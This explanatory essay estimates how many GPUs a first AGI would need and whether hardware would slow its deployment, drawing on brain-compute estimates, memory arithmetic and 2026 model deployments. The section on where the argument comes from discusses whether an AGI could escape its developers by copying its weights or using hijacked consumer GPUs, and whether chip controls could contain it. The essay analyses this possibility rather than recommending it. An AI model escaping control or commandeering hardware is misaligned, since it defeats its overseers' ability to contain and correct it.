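# Would a First AGI Need Thousands of Linked GPUs, and Would That Slow Its Deployment?

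## The argument and the terms it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. How much such a system would change, and how soon, depends partly on how many copies the available hardware can run at once. Some people argue that hardware will slow the spread of the first AGI, meaning the earliest system to reach that level, before years of work have made it cheaper to run. They expect it to need thousands of specialised chips linked by very fast networks. Such clusters take years to build, so on this view the system can spread only as fast as new clusters are built.

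Laid out in order, the argument runs:

1. One running copy of a first AGI needs very many chips.
2. Those chips need very fast links to one another.
3. Clusters with such links are few, and slow to build.
4. So the number of copies can grow only as fast as companies build clusters.

Whether the chips need fast links is an engineering question. An engineer who knows the model's size and the type of chip can calculate how much data must pass between chips and how long that takes. The pace of construction is also largely an engineering question, though it depends on power supply, permits and factory output too, and past projects give direct evidence about it. The number of chips is harder to estimate, because although it is easy to calculate from a design, nobody has the design of a first AGI. Any figure is therefore a forecast of what researchers will find and how inefficient their first attempt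 will be.

The conclusion is also a forecast, and it rests on two assumptions that the list leaves out. The first is that the clusters that exist when AGI arrives have little room for more copies (a lot of spare room is called a compute overhang). The second is that the hardware each copy needs does not shrink while new clusters are being built.

### Training, running and the machines that do both

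Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very long series of multiplications and additions whose results depend on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. A developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text and other data, measures its errors, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them, and repeats this for weeks or months. Running the model, which engineers call inference, uses the finished weights to produce an answer. The weights are stored as a file. After paying for the training, a developer can copy that file for almost nothing, but each copy needs a machine to run on.

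Training an AI can take far more computing than running it, and nobody knows how much more it will take for AGI. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) compares two guesses at the ratio. Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computing as one year of that engineer's work. For AI, Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk, had put the same ratio at several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference. This gap is a reason to be careful about inferring the size of the machine needed to run an AGI from the size of the cluster that trained it.

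The machine is mostly GPUs, processors that do thousands of simple calculations in parallel. Manufacturers first designed them for graphics, and most AI now runs on them or on similar chips such as Google's TPUs. People often count computing capacity in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, a GPU introduced in 2022. They measure speed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers a chip does each second.

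High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor and holds the weights while the model runs. It is fast for memory, but much slower than the processor. In a passage Byrnes quotes, the writer Jacob Cannell says the best GPUs of about 2022 could perform 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations per second but fetch only about 10<sup>12</sup> bytes per second from memory, or roughly a thousand operations for every byte fetched.

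A model too large for the HBM of one chip has to be spread over several, and the chips must pass intermediate results back and forth for every piece of text the model produces. The links that carry this traffic are called the interconnect. Their bandwidth is the amount of data they carry per second, and their latency is the time a message takes to arrive. The fastest links join a scale-up domain, a group of chips (a rack of 72 GPUs, for example) that works almost like one large chip. A slower scale-out network joins racks and buildings into a cluster.

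"Thousands of linked GPUs" can therefore mean either one model spread across all of them, with constant traffic between racks, or a complete model on each rack, with almost no traffic between them. The buildings would look much the same from outside, but only the first arrangement matches the argument's description of a first AGI.

### Replicas and instances

The phrase "one running copy" is similarly ambiguous, because it can mean a replica or an instance. A replica is one set of chips that holds one full copy of the weights. An instance is one running thread of work, such as one conversation or one software agent. A replica normally runs many instances at once because of the thousand-to-one gap between arithmetic and memory. Reading the weights from memory takes the same time for one instance as for several hundred, so operators use each read to process many instances together, which is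 called batching.

The post *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* estimates that, because of this gap, an operator needs around 1,000 simultaneous users to keep the hardware reasonably busy. If each user spends ten minutes a day on the service, that comes to about 144,000 users, and more to keep the service quick at all hours. A speaker quoted in the discussion of the post expects batches of 2,500 where 64 had been possible, and infers that running models will become as centralised as training them. Batching therefore gives companies a reason to run AI from a few large sites even when a single copy is small, so a concentration of GPUs in one place is weak evidence that one copy needs them all.

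An invented example shows how much turns on the distinction. Suppose a replica needs 72 GPUs and serves 300 instances. A firm with 71 GPUs cannot run the system properly at all, so the entry requirement is 72. But each instance, each "worker", costs 72 ÷ 300 = 0.24 of a GPU, or about a quarter of one. A company with 72,000 GPUs could run 1,000 replicas and 300,000 workers. More generally, if *G* is the number of suitable GPUs, *g* the number one replica needs and *k* the number of instances a replica serves, then the number of workers is

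*N* = *k* × *G* / *g*

with *G* / *g* rounded down to whole replicas. The argument concentrates on *g*. A large *g* does keep small players out. It limits the number of workers only if *k* is small, or if *G* is barely larger than *g*.

If a replica needs 10,000 GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 holds ten replicas. If each replica can serve only one instance, the owner has ten workers and must build another 10,000-GPU machine to get an eleventh. If each serves 10,000 instances, the owner has 100,000 workers on the same hardware. Byrnes describes something like the first case when he imagines an AGI trying to rebuild industry from salvage, one robot at a time. He concedes that the plan fails if running *N* robots in real time takes *N* × 10,000 high-end GPUs, since each additional robot would then need as many GPUs as the first.

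Memory limits *k*, though, because each instance keeps its own KV cache, a working memory that grows with the length of the text it is handling. Cannell points out that if one instance needs a terabyte of cache, and instances cannot share much of it, a thousand instances need about a thousand terabytes. An agent that works for days on one problem may need far more cache than a short conversation does. If long tasks cut the invented replica from 300 instances to 30, the entry requirement is still 72 GPUs, but each worker takes up 2.4 GPUs.

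### Where the argument comes from

The main claims appeared in late 2023 in online discussions of AI risk, which focused less on how fast a company could deploy an AGI than on whether the AGI could escape from the company. In one exchange, a commenter argued that future models may run at a useful speed only on specialised chips in a few data centres. Such a model could not escape, because a copied file of weights is useless without a machine that can run it. The commenter's example was a network with most of its possible connections missing, in no regular pattern. Ordinary GPUs run such a network little faster than a full one, while a chip designed for it could skip the calculations for the missing connections. Several generations of models might each need new chips, as had happened with computer graphics, and governments could then control AI by keeping the newest chips in known facilities.

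Another participant agreed that this might help to contain early systems but doubted that it would last. The participant said an AGI redesigned with a thorough understanding of how such systems work might even fit on an RTX 2070, a gaming card from 2018. The commenter replied that if a human-level system needs 800 H100s, chiefly for their memory, it occupies about 64 terabytes and would have to shrink 8,000-fold to fit in the gaming card's 8 gigabytes. By comparison, steam engines improved only about a hundredfold between the earliest working machines and the best modern ones, and physics allows little more.

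The reply was that AGI is a level of competence rather than one particular calculation, and there may be several very different ways to reach it. People who build the first one in a hurry, without a theory of what they are doing, will probably produce a design that is far from the best. Thermodynamics limits how efficient a steam engine can be, but no comparable theory gives the minimum hardware needed for a given level of competence.

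Whether an AGI could run on a single gaming card matters a great deal for whether it could escape, but a much smaller reduction in the GPUs it needs would be enough to speed up deployment. If better software cut the GPUs per replica by a factor of ten and each replica still served as many instances, the same clusters could run ten times as many workers without any new construction. So even someone who thinks an 8,000-fold reduction is fanciful can reject the claim that the number of copies will grow only as fast as the number of clusters.

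On the Effective Altruism Forum, Gerald Monroe makes a related argument that depends more on the links between GPUs. He supposes that a superintelligence, which he defines as a general system at least 10 percent better than the best living human at most tasks, needs at least 10,000 H100s. A hijacked network of a million consumer GPUs might match that in raw computing power, but he says it would still fail because each GPU would sit idle waiting for data to cross the network. This is an engineering claim that doesn't depend on the figure of 10,000, which Monroe assumes for the sake of argument. That figure is also for a system more capable than AGI, and he applies it to the most efficient design anyone is likely to find, so he assumes that later versions won't need much less.

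Other numbers in these discussions are just as poorly supported. One commenter started from 128 H100s for each instance of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and guessed that human-level performance might take around 1,000. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives the 128 only as a rumour. Even if the rumour was right, 128 must have been the size of a replica serving many conversations at once, because OpenAI had millions of users and could not have set aside 128 GPUs for each conversation. Treating the figure as the number of GPUs needed for one AI worker would overstate the requirement, perhaps by a factor of hundreds.

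A more careful participant estimated that a dangerous near-AGI would need anywhere from 100 to 100,000 GPUs, but added that if the number is near the top of that range, AGI will not arrive until better chips and algorithms have reduced it. Developers cannot finish and test a system they cannot run. The first AGI will therefore fit on some cluster that exists at the time, but it may need all of that cluster or only part of it.

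### The "very first AGIs"

Byrnes gives the plainest statement of the premise that the first AGI will be enormous, though he doubts it. In January 2023 he argued that AGI would eventually run on modest hardware (he estimated a single gaming PC). He also raised the objection that perhaps only the very first AGIs matter, and that those will be so inefficient that they can barely run on the biggest cluster available. Efficient versions would come later, when the world already had AGI and, if things had gone well, people had AGI helpers to advise them.

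Byrnes is unconvinced. He argues that researchers do far more experimenting on small clusters than on giant ones, so a startup or a university group might be the one to find a new method whose abilities grow much faster with added computing. That group might well push the method to human level on the machines it had, without first reworking it for the world's largest cluster. He also denies that the prospect of AGI helpers is a good reason to put off thinking about what happens after the first AGI.

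Byrnes's story about the small group is possible, but since 2023 the most capable models have kept coming from companies with very large clusters. The objection has a weakness that Byrnes does not press. Companies build their largest clusters in large part for training, and a model that needed a whole cluster to train may need only a small part of it to run. His own estimate is also compatible with an enormous first AGI, since it describes the hardware needed about three years after the method becomes widely known.

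Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of AGI. Byrnes means a system that can invent new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could, and he is confident that this will take important new ideas. A question about human-parity AI on the forecasting site Metaculus set a much lower bar, which Byrnes thinks a far bigger version of a familiar language model might meet by brute force. So a first AGI may need very many chips under the looser definition but not under the strict one, if meeting the strict one has to wait for a more efficient method.

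As of late 2026, the strongest models run in large data centres that serve very many users at once. If the first AGI is a successor to one of these models, its owner will already have that hardware.

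## Estimates drawn from the human brain

Nobody has the design of a first AGI, so several writers have estimated its hardware needs from the human brain, the one general intelligence that already exists. The brain does the intellectual work people do with a finite amount of computation, so a computer capable of the same amount would be powerful enough for AGI, given the right software. The brain's computation is therefore an upper bound on the minimum AGI requires. A first AGI could still use more, since engineers may well build something less efficient than a brain.

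*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is a detailed attempt at an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge over a river that has only one other bridge. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but fewer might also be enough.

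The smallest number may be much lower for some kinds of work. A neural network with fewer than 50 million weights can play chess better than any human, while a honeybee has around a billion synapses, or connections between nerve cells. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who finds it conceivable that science is a little like chess in this respect, and that a mind no smarter than a crow but designed for science would beat people at it. But he also told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to be close to as efficient as possible at some tasks, and to use most of its resources on them.

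### Counting synapses and spikes

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method. Nerve cells, or neurons, send each other brief electrical pulses called spikes. Whatever happens inside a neuron affects the brain's performance only if it changes the signals that the neuron sends, so a model that reproduces the signals can leave out the rest. The main calculation is:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

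This gives 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.1 × 1 = 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s at the low end and 10<sup>15</sup> × 1 × 100 = 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s at the high end.

The number of synapses comes from anatomical estimates of about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. Carlsmith uses a lower firing rate than many older estimates, some of which assumed 100 spikes per second, mainly because the brain's energy supply is limited. According to one study he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. For the last factor, the simplest model treats a spike's arrival as a single addition, which raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by the strength of the synapse. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP in case finer details matter. For instance, one published model uses 40 FLOP to calculate how the synapse's effect rises and fades over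 20 milliseconds.

Carlsmith also budgets between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for the computation that determines when it fires. Across 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, this again comes to 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. He thinks learning plausibly fits within the same range, and that slower or less precise kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, would add little.

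Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that the task requires more than 10<sup>21</sup>. The two numbers differ by a factor of a million, which is reasonable given how limited neuroscience still is. Researchers have had a wiring map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, they still had no simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

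The estimate can change greatly with the method. The formula counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse every millisecond, which would take 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, also scales up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. An old estimate of what the retina computes implies 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second for the whole brain. Newer neural networks that predict the retina's output imply 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. He treats the newer figures as only weak evidence that his main range is too low, partly because those networks may use far more arithmetic than the task requires.

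### The case for one gaming card

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's formula and lowers two of its factors. He considers 10<sup>14</sup> synapses a much better guess than 10<sup>15</sup>, which lowers the top of the range by a factor of 10. He also settles on one FLOP per spike, which lowers it by another factor of 100. Together, these changes bring the top of the range from 10<sup>17</sup> down to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. To support the second change, he cites a model of the main neurons of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, in which a neuron's computation amounts to a few logical ANDs and ORs.

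Byrnes then argues that even 10<sup>14</sup> is generous, because a programmer who understood the brain's methods wouldn't need to imitate its neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. In a December 2025 update, he adds the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to reproduce it perfectly on a 3,000-megahertz PC struggled to run the games at full speed, yet rougher imitations had worked well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. He guesses that avoiding such detailed imitation of the brain might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 100, but acknowledges that he offers no justification for that number.

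An RTX 4090, the best gaming card on sale when he wrote, performs about 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, so on this estimate one card can do roughly enough arithmetic.

Memory is the harder part of his case. Byrnes guesses that a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge that language models also hold, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. He supposes that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would compress to 100 GB and that it holds about 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person. That implies 1 GB for a tenth of the cortex and 10 GB for all of it. As a check, a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 GB. The card can read 1,000 GB per second, enough to go through the full 10 GB 100 times.

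In June 2024 Byrnes raised his upper limit from 10 GB to 100 GB. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, which might take 3 GB or substantially more by itself. Byrnes says the change makes little difference to his conclusion, because he had already left room for error. But it matters for his example, the RTX 4090, whose 24 GB of memory could easily hold 10 GB but not 100 GB. The true amount could still be small enough to fit, but the margin he had at 10 GB is gone.

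Byrnes gives a 75 percent chance that a single high-end gaming PC from January 2023 can run a human-level AGI at human speed, and an 85 percent chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 can run one at a fifth of human speed or faster. Both forecasts are for about three years after the method for building such an AGI becomes widely known, not for when the first AGI starts working. That period would be shorter if AGIs speed up the work and longer if only a few people know the method.

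### The case for 1,000 GPUs

Jacob Cannell, in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, expects early AGI to need 100 to 1,000 high-end GPUs. He also starts from the brain and thinks one GPU comes within about a factor of ten of the brain's arithmetic, but he expects a shortage of memory. If an AGI has to store even about one bit for each of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, it needs around 10 terabytes, which would fill 125 H100s at 80 GB each. Each agent running on those weights would need a further 10 to 100 GB for its current state.

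Reading memory is also a problem, because of the thousand-to-one gap between a GPU's arithmetic speed and its memory speed. A brain has no such gap, because a synapse stores its strength and applies it in the same place. A GPU cluster running a brain-like network for a single agent fetches each weight, uses it once and then waits for the next. A commenter on Byrnes's post makes the same point about the 4090, a gaming card. At roughly one byte per operation, 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second require 10<sup>14</sup> bytes per second, but a 4090 can fetch only 10<sup>12</sup>. One brain would therefore need 100 cards, even though one card's rated arithmetic speed is high enough.

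Another commenter, who assumed one byte for each of 68 trillion synapses, found that 17 H100s could do the arithmetic. But the weights alone would take up 68 terabytes, the memory of 850 H100s.

Byrnes replies that the number of synapses in a brain is a poor guide to how much knowledge it stores, because synapses also do calculations, and one fact used in 1,000 calculations may need 1,000 synapses. He adds that people seem to use only a small part of their memory at any moment. For example, someone looking at a painting may need a hint to recall a similar drawing from school, which would be odd if the brain searched all its knowledge several times a second. An AGI that worked the same way could leave most of its memory unread most of the time.

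Byrnes understood Cannell to be objecting that a system that stores its knowledge in less memory has to do more arithmetic to use it. Byrnes tests this against GPT-3. He estimates that GPT-3 uses 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP for something like one thought, while the language areas of the brain use about 3 × 10<sup>12</sup>. If so, GPT-3 is more compact and also uses less arithmetic. The first commenter put GPT-3's figure nearer 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> and the brain's anywhere from 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>12</sup>, which makes them about equal. Even on those numbers, the brain's bulkier storage doesn't seem to save much arithmetic.

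The same commenter, however, notes that the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth of the text a language model needs, and suggests that its size helps it learn faster. Byrnes partly agreed in 2024, conceding that he had confused the amount of useful information in a brain with its capacity to store information. He now thinks that spare capacity helps with learning. He pictures it as a huge number of hypotheses, nearly all false, which the brain keeps in case evidence for one of them builds up. A developer could delete these after training, but Byrnes also believes that a real AGI must keep learning while it works, so it might have to keep them. He answers that they would matter less than 1 percent of the time. That would reduce the memory speed required more than the amount, because the system would still have to store them, though possibly in slower and cheaper memory.

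The estimates also differ in how much arithmetic an AGI needs, but the main disagreement is about whether it needs 10 to 100 GB of memory or 10 TB. Knowledge of the brain doesn't settle this, because nobody knows how much of the information stored in synapses an AGI would need. The memory that existing language models use is more direct evidence.

### From FLOP/s to GPUs

To convert an estimate into GPUs, divide the computation required, *F*, by what each GPU really delivers, which is its peak speed *P* times the fraction *u* of the peak that it achieves:

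GPUs = *F* / (*P* × *u*)

An H100 peaks at about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s at the precision most AI uses, and 30 percent is a reasonable value for *u* when the chips are busy.

When Byrnes wrote, 108 people had answered Metaculus' *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability* (2019). Their median estimate was 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, which he considers at least 3,000 times too high. He found only one specific argument for such numbers in the discussion. It starts from the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, and assumes that the brain works within a factor of a hundred or so of that limit. Byrnes replies that neurons spend much of their energy moving signals along nerve fibres, which involves no computation.

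| Estimate | FLOP/s | H100s at peak | H100s at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end of main range | 10<sup>13</sup> | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Byrnes | 10<sup>14</sup> | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 | 3 |
| Carlsmith, high end of main range | 10<sup>17</sup> | 100 | 330 |
| Metaculus, median that Byrnes cites | 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 300 | 1,000 |
| Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 10<sup>21</sup> | 1,000,000 | 3,300,000 |

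A later Metaculus forecast, from 126 forecasters, had a median of 1.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, but the median alone suggests more agreement than there was. The middle half of the forecast ran from about 3.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> to 5.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, or from less than one H100 at peak to 54,000 H100s.

The table counts only arithmetic. Carlsmith warns against using his figures to judge which real computers would be good enough, because he calculated them as if memory and communication never slow the processor. Cannell argues that they do. If a GPU running one brain-like agent achieves a thousandth of its peak, then *u* is 0.001, and Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s takes 1,000 H100s instead of one.

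By these estimates, a first AGI would need only a single chip if each spike is equivalent to about one FLOP, the useful knowledge fits in tens of gigabytes, and programmers can use the brain's methods without copying its neurons. It would need hundreds of chips, or about a thousand, if it must store something for every synapse, and several thousand if it must also update every synapse every millisecond. Those updates would require 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, which is the output of 1,000 H100s at peak or 3,300 at 30 percent utilization.

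Even if the high estimates are right, each agent may need far fewer GPUs. Cannell expects a cluster of 1,000 GPUs to run 100 to 1,000 agents at human speed or faster, or one to ten GPUs per agent. This estimate supports the claim that a first AGI needs a large machine, but counts against the claim that copies will be scarce. At that ratio, a company with 100,000 such GPUs could run 10,000 to 100,000 agents.

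Cannell says this requires the agents to share most of their memory, including their skills and concepts. If each agent learned so much on the job that it needed its own 10 terabytes, it would occupy 125 H100s, and the same company could run only 800 agents. An AGI that rewrites a large part of its own weights as it works would therefore spread much more slowly than one that shares its weights with other agents and keeps its own notes separately.

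### First designs and efficient ones

None of these figures is a direct estimate for the first AGI. Carlsmith asks how much computation would be enough with the right software. Byrnes allows about three years of improvement, and the Metaculus question concerns the requirement five years after the first demonstration. A first system could use more computation than any of these figures. It could also use less, because the brain is not the most efficient design possible.

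Byrnes lists ways he might be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation, make up for it with scale, and still not have found it a few years later. The first two parts of this scenario describe fairly well the enormous first AGI in the argument about slow deployment. If such a system were 10,000 times less efficient than his estimate, it would need 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, the same as the millisecond-by-millisecond simulation.

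Byrnes's later work suggests that the inefficient period would be short. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that a new kind of AI will go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. If so, a company would hardly have time to deploy a wasteful first version before a better one replaced it. But Byrnes acknowledges that this view is unusual and that language models have developed very differently. His prediction depends on AGI coming from a new, more brain-like method. If the first AGI instead descends from today's language models, its size will depend on how those models work, and the brain is weak evidence about that.

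The brain is better evidence about how far the computing requirement could fall after the first AGI. Suppose the first AGI needs the full arithmetic of 10,000 H100s, or 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. If Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough, better software could in principle cut that by a factor of 10,000. Someone who expects the requirement to stay in the thousands of GPUs has to explain why engineers would stop so far short of the brain's efficiency. However, we can't infer from the brain how many years the improvement would take.

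## Memory and the number of chips one model needs

For a language model, the smallest replica is the smallest group of chips whose combined memory holds all the weights, plus the KV cache of every instance running on them:

*g* ≥ (*W* × *b* + *k* × *c*) / *M*

As before, *g* is the number of chips in a replica and *k* is the number of instances it serves. *W* is the number of weights (parameters), *b* is the number of bytes per weight, *c* is the size of one instance's KV cache, and *M* is the memory of one chip. With *k* = 1, the formula gives the entry requirement. Each additional instance adds *c* / *M* of a chip.

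### A worked example

The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3.8 in August 2026. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, making it one of the largest models whose weights anyone can download. Developers often train models with 16 bits (two bytes) per weight and then round the weights to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. Rounding seems to do little harm to Qwen3.8. vLLM (2026), an open-source project that makes software for running models, reports that a 4-bit version correctly answered 92 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems and an 8-bit version 88 percent, a difference small enough to be chance.

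At 4 bits (0.5 bytes) each, the 2.4 trillion weights take up 1.2 TB. Nvidia's B300 GPU has 288 GB of memory, so five GPUs could hold the weights (1,200 / 288 ≈ 4.2).

In practice it takes a few more GPUs. The 4-bit file is 1.45 TB because some layers stay at higher precision, according to *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, vLLM's guide to running the model. Holding that file takes six GPUs. The guide allows about a fifth more memory for everything else, which raises the number to seven. The usual way of dividing the work needs the number of GPUs to be a power of two, so the total is eight. The guide lists 16 GPUs for the 8-bit version and 24 for the 16-bit version.

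The KV cache comes on top. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or parts of words. For every token so far, the model stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, that let it look back at the earlier text. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate the size as:

KV cache = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

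The description that Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published with the weights lists 92 layers, but only 23 keep a cache that grows with the text. The other 69 keep a running summary of fixed size. Each of the 23 layers has 4 heads, or separate sets of keys and values, and each head stores a key and a value of 256 numbers each per token. At one byte per number, the cache takes 2 × 23 × 4 × 256 = 47,104 bytes per token. At the model's maximum of about a million tokens, the length of several long novels, one instance's cache needs 48 GB, or a sixth of a B300's memory, so it barely affects the entry requirement.

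Running many instances at once does take a lot of memory. In a test on eight GPUs, vLLM's software could fit 25 requests of 262,144 tokens each, or 506 requests of 9,240 tokens each. That is about a third of a GPU for each long request and 1/63 of a GPU for each short one. By the formula, nearly 70 of the long requests should fit, but the software also needs working memory and apparently stores parts of the cache twice.

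### Why generating text waits for memory

A language model first processes the whole prompt (prefill) and then writes its answer one token at a time (decoding). During prefill, a GPU uses each weight it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens at once, so arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs. During decoding, each token depends on the one before it, so the GPUs have to fetch the weights again for each new token.

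Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, estimate the time per token as the arithmetic time or the memory time, whichever is longer, plus the delay while chips exchange results. The memory time is:

(weights read + KV cache read, in bytes) / combined memory bandwidth

Qwen3.8 uses only 95 billion of its weights for each token, for reasons explained below. At 4 bits each, those weights take up 47.5 GB. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) lists Nvidia's B200 at 8 TB per second of memory bandwidth and 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. Eight of these GPUs would need at least 0.74 milliseconds to read the weights but only about 0.01 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, which is two operations per weight. With a single user, the processors would be idle about 99 percent of the time.

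Batching uses some of that idle time. With one request at a time, vLLM's eight GPUs wrote 101 tokens per second. With 128 at once, each request got 18 tokens per second, but together they got about 2,340. The same hardware produced 23 times as much text, and each user waited 5.5 times as long for it. (Reading time alone would have allowed about 1,350 tokens per second for the single user. Much of the gap is time spent passing results between chips and starting thousands of small calculations.)

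The instances in a batch share the weights but not their KV caches, so each added instance increases the time spent reading caches. In GPT-3, the attention step did about one operation per byte of cache it read, whatever the batch size. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* argues that newer designs have largely removed this problem. DeepSeek's R1 model stores keys and values in compressed form, which makes its cache 67 times smaller per token than GPT-3's and lets the processor do over a hundred times as much work per byte. Memory can still limit speed, though. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) calculates that a DeepSeek-style model serving 64 instances on 16 Nvidia H20 GPUs does about 11 operations per byte, too few to keep even the H20's fairly weak processor busy.

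### Mixture-of-experts models

Qwen3.8 uses only a small share of its weights at a time because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains 512 blocks of weights, called experts. A small router selects 10 of them for each token, and one more expert processes every token. The model therefore does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 95 billion parameters, which is 4 percent of Qwen3.8's full size.

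A mixture-of-experts design doesn't save memory, however. Patel and Singh point out that all the experts have to stay loaded, since the next token may need any of them. An ordinary model with 95 billion parameters would fit on a single B300 even at 16 bits. The mixture-of-experts design raises the minimum to eight GPUs at 4 bits, without increasing the arithmetic per token.

The design also needs larger batches. If the router chose at random, 128 tokens would use about 92 percent of the experts in a layer, so the GPUs would have to read nearly all the weights, yet each expert would handle only two or three tokens. Giving each expert 256 tokens would take about 13,000 instances running at once. An operator who wants to use the hardware well therefore has a reason to build a replica much larger than the minimum and run thousands of instances on it.

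### What a 1,000-GPU replica would take

A thousand B300s have 288 TB of memory. To fill it with weights alone, a model would need 576 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, 240 times as many as Qwen3.8. At 16 bits it would still need 144 trillion, or 60 times as many.

Model sizes don't seem to be growing fast enough for one model to need 1,000 of these GPUs soon. Patel and Singh cite unconfirmed reports that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters in 2023. Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, about one and a half times as many. The leading American companies keep their model sizes secret, and their best models may be considerably larger. But those models would have to be about 200 times larger than Kimi K3 to need 1,000 GPUs.

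The brain estimates give similar results. One 4-bit weight for each of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses would fill 174 B300s. With 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the number Byrnes thinks is too high, the weights would fill more than 1,000. Cannell's estimate of 10 TB would fit on 35.

A long enough working memory could fill 1,000 B300s by itself. With Qwen3.8's design, a single instance would need a cache of about 6 billion tokens to do so. An agent that wrote 100 tokens per second without a break, and kept them all in its cache, would take nearly two years to fill the chips. With GPT-3's design, which takes 4.7 MB per token, it would take a week.

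So the answer depends heavily on the design, and developers have been working to shrink the cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its September model, reports that the part of the cache that grows with the text takes up 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than in the company's first model. At that rate, the same agent would take about a century to fill the 1,000 GPUs. DeepSeek also stores caches for later use on solid-state drives or in ordinary server memory, so an agent's older memories don't have to occupy GPUs when it isn't using them.

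These designs save memory by compressing or skipping much of the earlier text, and a first AGI might need more detail than they keep. Still, long memory is more likely to make each worker more expensive than to prevent a company from running one. The terabyte of cache in Cannell's example would fill three and a half B300s per agent.

### How many GPUs operators really use

Published deployments use from two to several hundred GPUs for one model. The largest number comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). At 8 bits each, the model's 671 billion parameters would fit on nine of DeepSeek's 80 GB H800 GPUs. But the report gives the "minimum deployment unit" as 32 GPUs for prefill and another 320 for decoding.

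In the decoding unit, each GPU holds one expert from each mixture-of-experts layer. The 256 ordinary experts take up 256 GPUs, and the other 64 GPUs hold spare copies of the busiest experts and copies of the expert that handles every token. The word "minimum" refers to DeepSeek's targets for speed and efficiency. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a different DeepSeek arrangement that uses 144 GPUs for decoding. vLLM (2026) can run a 4-bit version of DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model of the same size, on only two 288 GB GPUs.

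The DeepSeek report's figures imply that the 320 GPUs had room for about 8,000 instances at once, or 0.04 of a GPU per instance, because each expert usually handled up to 256 tokens at a time and each token went to 8 of the 256 ordinary experts.

Deployments of the 2026 models are generally closer to the minimum:

| Model | Chip and its memory | Chips used | Fewest that hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
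| DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit (decoding) | H800, 80 GB | 320, or 144 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 4-bit | B300, 288 GB | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8, 4-bit | B300, 288 GB | 8 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8, 8-bit | GB300, 288 GB | 16 | 9 |
| Qwen3.8, 8-bit | Huawei Ascend, 64 GB | 64 | 39 |
| Kimi K3, 4-bit | B300, 288 GB | 8 | 6 |
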